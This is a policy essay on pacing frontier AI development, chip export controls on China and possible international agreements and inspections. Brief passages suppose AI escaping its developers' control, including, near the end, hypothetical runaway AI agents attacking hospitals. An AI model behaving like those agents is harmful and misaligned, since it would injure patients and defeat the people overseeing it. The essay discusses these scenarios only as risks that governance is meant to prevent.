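In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts that governments will probably try to pace AI, but says nobody yet knows what that would involve. He warns that without worked-out methods, policymakers in a hurry will adopt a flawed one. A waiting period is easier to specify than most methods, and annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how one could work.

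While training a model, a developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Under this proposal, the developer would send an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short code calculated from the checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a waiting period had passed. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults in more capable models take longer to show up. The auditor could release one named checkpoint from the wait early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage.

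A company might try to avoid the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count as a new model. The proposal deals with this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up. Someone still has to judge when a model has become "substantially more capable", and a developer that judged wrongly would face a penalty.

A hash identifies a model but doesn't reveal how the company uses it. A researcher could ask the new model for advice on training its successor and call the conversation a safety test. An embedded evaluator with access to the usage records would have a fair chance of noticing if hundreds of staff did this, but probably not if only a few did. Detecting only widespread use may be enough, because automated research at scale requires running many copies for long periods, which would leave obvious traces in the records.

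Breaches also need to have consequences once they are detected. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, an evaluator could report a breach, but nobody could fine the company for it. Karpf also notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's share sale despite his concern about the commercial race.

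### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law makes a voluntary slowdown harder to arrange. In the United States, it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output or hold back better products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. A joint promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei accepted in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

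*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be risky because executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, wages or how to keep out new competitors. Congress could limit any exemption to safety standards and waiting periods, and require officials to attend the meetings.

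A mandatory waiting period avoids most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't have to agree on anything with its competitors. Anthropic can also keep its own 14-day wait without an exemption, since it decided on it alone. Irving's temporary halt is less clear-cut, because a company that publicly offers to stay stopped if others join it comes close to proposing a deal.

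### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei's main objection to a complete pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This concern also applies, to a lesser degree, to his own proposal. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, six 90-day waits would set American companies back nine months, which is most or all of that lead, while six 14-day waits would set them back only six weeks.

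Amodei would pair domestic limits with stronger export controls, a ban on Chinese companies' remote access to datacenters, and better protection of model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If the leaders slowed down, rivals that rely heavily on distillation would slow somewhat too, because they would have less to copy. Still, a longer slowdown would make the plan more dependent on the controls working.

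Competition between American companies is a simpler problem, because one law can bind them all. This competition also explains the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, since a company with a lead of only a few months could lose it by waiting 90 days alone. In the November essay, he warns against relying on self-regulation, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public even if every other company followed them.

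Other executives welcomed the idea of slowing down when Amodei first raised it in September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was considering slower development, and it had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. They were responding to a general call for pacing, and Amodei did not propose a number of days until more than two months later. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models, disagreed.

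### If self-improvement is ordinary progress

Some people doubt that there is a runaway loop to control. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances because investors keep spending more and, over the longer term, because computing keeps getting cheaper. It claims that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for investment. It also argues that a pause would frighten investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress, and that restarting would be difficult. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

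METR found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. That is evidence against this view, though METR studied only one company and its estimate was uncertain. The fear of an AI winter is a better argument against a complete halt than against a waiting period, which would let companies keep training and selling models. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay and its 14-day wait, which suggests that investors did not see the news as the start of a winter, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

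More generally, the formula implies that a 90-day wait causes long delays only if self-improvement is powerful, which is when the delay is most needed. If each new model speeds up AI research by only 10%, the wait sets research back by about eight days. A fixed limit on research compute, by contrast, slows progress whether or not AI is doing the research. Under the waiting rule, companies would still have to pay for record-keeping and audits, and their researchers would have to work with slightly older tools.

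### From essay to bill

It is unclear whether a federal waiting period would become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thought Republicans had learned from the midterm elections that doing nothing hurt them politically.

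California may act first. In early December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. From 1 April 2027, they would have to wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using it internally to automate AI research. During the wait, they could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. Any change to the weights would restart the wait, so a company could not complete it with an early version and then substitute a better one.

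SB 27 would also cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The cap would make up for the main weakness of a waiting period, which is that research continues with the previous model. But because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its chips could double its research compute without breaking the law.

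## Does withholding chips from China buy time?

A waiting period under California or US federal law would not slow a company in China. The main American tool for doing that is export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or services to certain countries. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei thinks these restrictions may be the most important defence against AI-powered dictatorship. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks they give up a huge market and push China to build its own chip industry sooner.

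### From chips to workers

Companies can export a controlled product if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants them a licence. BIS refuses licences by default for some products and decides case by case for others. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels, the servers that contain them, and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and its newer, faster Blackwell chips all need licences for China. Other rules cover equipment for making advanced chips, such as the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

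Advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them are a bottleneck because so few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one of those machines to China. The machines are easier to control than a new training method, which can be emailed abroad, because each one is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

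AI companies use chips to train models, to run experiments that lead to better models, and to run the finished ones. For finished models the arithmetic is simple:

number of copies = chips available / chips needed per copy

A country with twelve times as many equally good chips as its rival can run twelve times as many copies of the same model, or give each copy more chips to make it work faster, up to a point. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects an advantage in compute to reinforce itself, because the country that can run more experiments will find more efficient ways to train models.

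### The critical window

Amodei's case for the controls depends on timing. China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and he thinks powerful AI will very likely arrive before it catches up. If so, a chip withheld now would matter far more than one withheld in the 2030s. If AI can build better AI, the country that develops powerful AI first may also extend its lead. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic has estimated that powerful AI may emerge by 2027, and argues that controls are most valuable if the government applies them immediately. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes restricting China's compute as half of a strategy. The other half is using industrial policy and partnerships abroad to increase US compute.

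The controls also matter to people who want to slow AI down. Amodei hopes that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026 from the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too.

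These two uses of a lead compete. If American companies spend a year of the lead making their models safer, the country no longer has that year as a military margin. Amodei believes the lead can be large enough for democracies to take more care and still win comfortably, so his plan depends on the size of the lead.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the first country to reach powerful AI will stay ahead. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether full self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have effects that build up gradually. If the effects are gradual, a country that arrives a year late would lose little more than that year. The dates are also uncertain. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, China will have had well over a decade to build its own chip industry. Amodei would withhold the chips even in that case, because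 he thinks China is determined to make its own whatever the United States does, and that American sales would only help its AI companies in the meantime.

### Four years of changing rules

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded the controls since 2022, though not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

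The new administration also reversed itself on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 13 January 2026 BIS went further and moved the H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) places the H200 in the class just below the frontier. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

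BIS licensed more Chinese buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), but few chips followed. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Beijing was partly responsible, as it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

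On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, although it still had American approval to sell it there. The decision was the company's own, and a later management or government could reverse it.

### The November rule

It was simpler for Chinese companies to rent American chips in another country, a legal practice known as remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these rentals in the summer, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to them. In November, BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

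The rule took effect on 19 November. It restricts supplying chips rather than renting out compute. Anyone who supplies chips to a datacenter needs a licence if they know the datacenter will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A datacenter that already serves such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports.

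"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need between five and ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under California's SB 53. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. BIS adds up the performance of datacenters that share work over a network, but a Chinese company might still rent below the limit at many unconnected sites. Those sites would be well suited to running thousands of copies of a finished model, though not to training a large one.

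To curb smuggling, BIS also now requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. It made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, and it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the unenforced controls on model weights. Rhodium Group reports that on 23 November Commerce added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of channelling at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

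In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step. But the rule doesn't cover datacenters in the United States, because chips installed there are never exported. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these datacenters supply about 13% of China's remote access. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns a minority stake.

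Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and that earlier policy had allowed remote access on purpose. He is right about training, because a company can keep the weights of a model it trained on rented chips. But a cloud provider can cut off a customer, and American agencies can monitor a datacenter in Virginia more easily than one in Shenzhen. That is probably why Chinese companies do most of their renting outside the United States.

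### Bills before Congress

An administration can reverse a rule as quickly as it issued one, but several bills would make the chip controls harder to undo. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Under such a law, Congress could have blocked the H200 sales that BIS made possible in January without a congressional vote.

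The MATCH Act would press allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict chip-making tools as strictly as America does, and would extend American controls to their companies if they did not. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that American controls have historically been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, so foreign suppliers have made the sales that American companies could not. Amodei supports both bills and wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and tools with each other while denying them to adversaries.

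The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips directly, which could bring American datacenters under export controls. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are.

### How much time strict controls might buy

Rhodium Group compared two policies by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips but channels the business through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the government enforces the limits on remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under both policies, the ratio in 2030 depends on how fast China's own chip production grows.

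A simple formula turns these ratios into time. If American compute is g times China's and grows by a factor of r each year, the United States had as much as China has now

ln g / ln r

years ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that companies' stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. The table uses that figure for r and gives the resulting lead in brackets.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
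|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (2.1 years) | 5 times (1.8 years) | 3 times (1.2 years) |
| Strict | 12 times (2.7 years) | 17 times (3.1 years) | 5 times (1.8 years) |

Strict enforcement therefore adds about seven months to the lead in 2027. By 2030 it adds about seven months if Chinese production grows quickly and sixteen if production grows slowly. These periods would be longer if American compute grew more slowly than 2.5-fold a year.

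A lead in compute has so far produced a smaller lead in models. Rhodium starts its strict scenario from a sixfold gap in compute, or about two years, while Amodei puts the American lead in models at 6 to 12 months. If each year of extra compute continued to yield three to six months in models, strict enforcement would add about two to four months in 2027, and four to eight by 2030 in the most favourable case. Even eight months is less than the nine that American companies would lose to six 90-day waiting periods if each new model doubled the speed of research. The waits would total about 18 months, but research would continue during each one. Extra compute might yield a longer lead once AI systems do most of the research, because extra chips would then amount to extra researchers, but experience so far supports only the lower ratio.

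National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. Suppose five American companies shared the country's compute equally and China pooled all of its own in one project. With a twelvefold gap, each American company would have 2.4 times as much compute as the Chinese project, but with a threefold gap it would have only 60% as much. The difference between Rhodium's best and worst cases could therefore determine whether a Chinese project could have more compute than any American company.

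Rhodium predicts a muddled middle path between the two policies, partly because Washington fears retaliation. That fear is reasonable, since *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China dominant in critical raw materials. A middle path could be worse than either policy, because Beijing would keep replacing American chips while smugglers and foreign datacenters kept supplying them.

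### Do the controls help Huawei?

The most common objection is that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia now give their money and their engineers' attention to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. James reports that Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived in August.

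China's chips are still far behind. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates from public specifications that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. China can make up for some of this by linking more chips together, and it leads in energy, which weaker chips use more of. But controls on chip-making tools limit how many good chips Chinese factories can produce. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group warned in February 2025 that American policy assumed these limits would hold back Chinese production. Its range for 2030 shows how much still depends on that assumption.

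When Washington offered H200s to China, Beijing rationed them in 2026 rather than buying eagerly, which is rough evidence against the claim that American sales could keep China dependent. A House investigation, described in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), concluded that the Chinese government wants control of the entire AI supply chain. This supports Amodei's view that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells. Nvidia's defenders could answer that the controls caused China's distrust, because losing access to the H20 in April 2025 and regaining it in July gave China good reason to want another supplier.

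Rhodium's figures can also be used to test the objection in the worst case for strict controls, where they make Chinese chip production take off and a transactional policy would have kept it weak. The gap in 2027 is then twelve times under strict controls and seven times under the transactional policy, and in 2030 it is five times under either. Strict controls would do better in the early years and no worse in 2030, but after that China would have a strong chip industry of its own, and the United States would have lost both the market and the leverage. In that case, the choice depends largely on whether the decisive years come before or after 2030.

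Selling finished chips to China might weaken demand for Huawei's, but selling chip-making tools would help Huawei make more. So someone who opposes the chip ban because it encourages Chinese self-reliance has reason to want strict controls on tools, and could support the MATCH Act while opposing OVERWATCH.

### Lost sales and influence

Huang argues that revenue from China would help pay for Nvidia's next chips, and that Chinese engineers who learn to program Nvidia's chips tend to keep using them. If they switch to Huawei, their software will suit Huawei's chips, and other countries may adopt both. Huang has said that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country". Supporters of a transactional policy add that China's dependence on American chips is useful in a crisis, because the United States could threaten to cut off the supply.

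The revenue argument is sound but limited. Controls also impose compliance costs on American companies and can lose them customers abroad, as American Action Forum points out. But the H200 episode suggests that lifting the controls might not recover much of the money, since Beijing also limits what its companies buy, and a 25% tariff on a few chips raises very little for the government.

Influence is harder to assess, because selling American hardware doesn't guarantee that people use American AI. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the datacenters that secure America's advantage in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A threat to cut off supply also works only until China has enough chips of its own, and an American government that expected powerful AI within two years would have to carry out the threat almost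 immediately.

Withholding chips also harms countries that are not party to the dispute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Southeast Asia after the November rule. Datacenter operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Governments in the region may conclude that American chips are too risky, and the United States would then lose some of the influence that both camps want.

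### Smuggled chips

Export controls now look less effective than they did in January, when Amodei wrote that they "appear to mostly just work". Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, several times the 200,000 that ByteDance and Tencent could have received under their American licences.

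Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Ordinary servers, which are legal, account for some of the gap. But the shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that suggests AI servers. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and its full estimate relies on private sources, so the total is less certain than the pattern in the trade data. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from Chinese government records, trade data and company filings, which show restricted chips reaching China through university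 purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

The controls still have some effect despite leaks on this scale, because smugglers charge for the risk and cannot offer reliable deliveries or Nvidia's technical support. But if the leaks continue, a government could pass stricter rules and gain little. The licences for Southeast Asia should help, though Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the remote-access estimate, expects smugglers to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

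The Chip Security Act tries to solve this by tracking the chips. One method uses the time a chip takes to reply to a message to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could not get a reply that quickly from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

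The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that the plan could do more harm than good. The key would sit in a sealed part of the chip that protects customers' data from compromised software, and connecting that part to a tracking network would create a new way to attack it. The network would need between 39 and 500 trusted servers, which hackers could disable or mislead by delaying messages. Some controlled chips lack the sealed part, and a solution built into new hardware would do nothing about chips already in use. R Street also objects that supporters are moving the bill through Congress as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which leaves little room to debate these trade-offs.

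The government should answer the security objection before making tracking compulsory, because a flaw in the leading AI chips would endanger American companies most of all. The objection about delays is weaker, because a delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Delays would therefore cause false alarms at datacenters that follow the rules, but wouldn't hide a chip in Shenzhen. Congress could first test the system on a small number of exports, and pay for more inspectors in the meantime. American Action Forum reports that enforcement officials cannot track AI chips effectively at scale, and inspectors can count the chips in a datacenter without any change to the chips.

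### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have built strong models with limited compute. DeepSeek's were the first to attract wide attention, and by August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models, even though they dominated in chips. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies are making their progress in AI less dependent on the number of chips they have. CNAS disagrees, arguing that the country with more compute can apply the same efficient methods on a larger scale.

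Each side is right about a different kind of danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. If that continues, a developer with a twelfth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 2.3 years through better algorithms alone. Chip controls can only delay a danger that comes from a fixed ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The delay is valuable if governments use it to stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection.

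Military and economic competition depends more on relative than on absolute strength. If the United States and China learn the same methods, both can do more with each chip, and the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. That ratio would shrink only if Chinese researchers found better methods and kept them secret, or if extra compute brought the leader less and less benefit.

Copying American models is a quicker way around the controls. Distilling a model or stealing its weights would save a Chinese company much of the compute that the original developer used. But the company would still need chips to run the model. With a twelfth of America's compute, China could run only one copy for every twelve in the United States.

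## Can rival governments agree on limits?

Export controls can slow China's AI companies, but they don't make those companies more careful. An engineered plague or an escaped model would cross borders whichever country it came from, so many people who fear powerful AI want rival governments to accept the same limits. Such an agreement would be difficult because each government would need good reason to believe the other was complying.

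Suppose a government is tempted to run a secret AI project. Let G be what it would gain if the project succeeded, P what it would lose if other states caught it in time, and d the chance that they would. Cheating pays if

(1 − d)G > dP

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a better-than-even chance of detection is enough to deter a government from cheating. If a lead in powerful AI is worth ten times the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed about 91%. But the gain shrinks, and may even become negative, if the government's leaders think a rushed project would probably escape their control. The chance of detection needed therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the leaders believe the technology is.

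Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that admits other countries if they meet certain conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Other proposals are a treaty that caps or halts the training of frontier models and a joint project in which rival states build the most advanced AI together.

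| Approach | What keeps members in | What a cheat gains | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Access to chips, markets and shared defence | Money from reselling chips, or companies attracted by laxer rules | Chip records, trade data and outside testers |
| Deterrence | Fear of sabotage | Dominance, if the project finishes before a rival acts | Spying, perhaps inspections |
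| Treaty | Fear of disaster, plus any agreed penalties | A lead over every country that complied | Chip counts, monitoring and inspectors |
| Joint project | Access to the project's models | A private project that uses the shared methods | The same checks as for a treaty |

### A coalition with conditions

Under the plan Amodei published in June 2026, member countries would share chips and chip-making tools freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so companies would not face different tests in each country. They would also pool intelligence, produce cyberdefences and drones together, and coordinate drug approvals so that new medicines reached patients sooner. In return, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards on its own use of AI. Amodei would start with democracies and admit other countries as they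 met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

The incentives to join are strong, because few countries can get frontier chips any other way. Enforcement is the weak point, because Amodei doesn't specify who would decide whether a member had broken the rules, or how the others would expel it. The most important members would also be the hardest to expel. The coalition could hardly do without the Netherlands, the home of ASML, or the United States, even if an American government used AI for mass surveillance.

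The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as walling democracies off from autocracies. Amodei does want the coalition to contain regimes that remain committed to repression. Containment limits what those regimes can buy, but gives them no reason to be careful with the AI they already have. In September, Amodei proposed that democracies also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and called verification a serious challenge.

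### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that China would try to stop the United States from building superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States kept control of it, it could dictate terms to China, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

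They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

- spying on a developer's staff and messages
- secret tampering, for example with training data, so that the finished model is disappointing
- open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply
- missile strikes on the datacentre
- wider hostilities, or threats against targets unrelated to AI

A state could bury its datacentres, but building them would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear how it would escalate, build large datacentres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

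*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it. If developers became very good at protecting their projects from hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

A government would also struggle to know when to attack. No single event as clear as a missile launch marks the point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen messages. The government might attack too late if it waited for certainty, but acting early might start a war over a datacentre used only to run chatbots.

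### A treaty or a joint laboratory

A treaty could cap the compute used in any one training run or forbid the training of more capable models altogether. Lifland would use a pause to seek such a deal with China, and Favaro and Clark of Anthropic have argued for a temporary version. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a treaty to fail because armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that it would treat as a signal to stop, and because without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. The Biological Weapons Convention supports their case. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, an original party, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

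This is a strong objection to a treaty without inspections, but deterrence needs inspections too. Hendrycks and colleagues want them so that states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and they also suggest joint off-switches. A treaty enforced by sabotage would be much like this form of deterrence. Writing down the limits beforehand would be safer, because each side would know what might provoke an attack.

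A joint AI project is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once the controls were working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto over punishments. A joint AI project would raise the same dispute over who goes first, because American companies would have to share their methods before anyone could be sure that China had closed its frontier projects.

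One advantage of a joint project over a halt is that its members would still get powerful AI, so they would have less to gain from building it in secret. But the project would also concentrate the world's most capable models in one institution, where a single theft or political takeover could be disastrous.

### What inspectors could see

Verification would naturally start with counting AI chips, because so few companies make them. Inspectors could take production records from TSMC and other manufacturers, match each chip to a declared site and make surprise visits to check. They would have trouble tracing chips that have already disappeared, including restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China. For an accurate count, China would have to declare chips that the United States never allowed it to buy, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese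 factories that make Huawei's chips.

Satellites can find the largest datacentres. A site that draws a gigawatt holds roughly half a million chips and is almost impossible to hide. But a secret site with 10,000 H200 chips would draw only 15 to 20 megawatts, about as much as 15,000 American homes. Smugglers may have brought about 100 times as many chips into China. At 40% of their top speed, the 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in five to ten months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then three years later about 370 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. The treaty's cap would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

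Chip counts and satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. The same datacentre can answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI researchers designing the next model. Inspectors would have to read usage records and code to tell the difference, and an inspector who learned a valuable training method could take it home. In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could instead examine everything on site and report only whether the developer had complied. Each government would still have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspecting AI.

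Amodei regards evaluators embedded in companies as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The US government might well accept METR in that role, but it would be far more reluctant to give a Chinese inspector the access of an Anthropic employee, and the Chinese government would be just as reluctant to give an American inspector similar access to Chinese companies. A neutral international agency would be more acceptable, but it would need specialists whom both sides trusted.

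### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). After meeting in Washington in September, they put two measures in writing. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), announced the same measures. It also reported that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese list calls it AI.

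Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. It could be useful if, for example, runaway American AI agents attacked Chinese hospitals, because Beijing might otherwise take the attack for an act of war. But a government can ignore a call, and according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

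*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges about how to test advanced models before release. Such exchanges would be a useful step towards a treaty, because two governments can hardly ban a dangerous ability unless both can recognise it.

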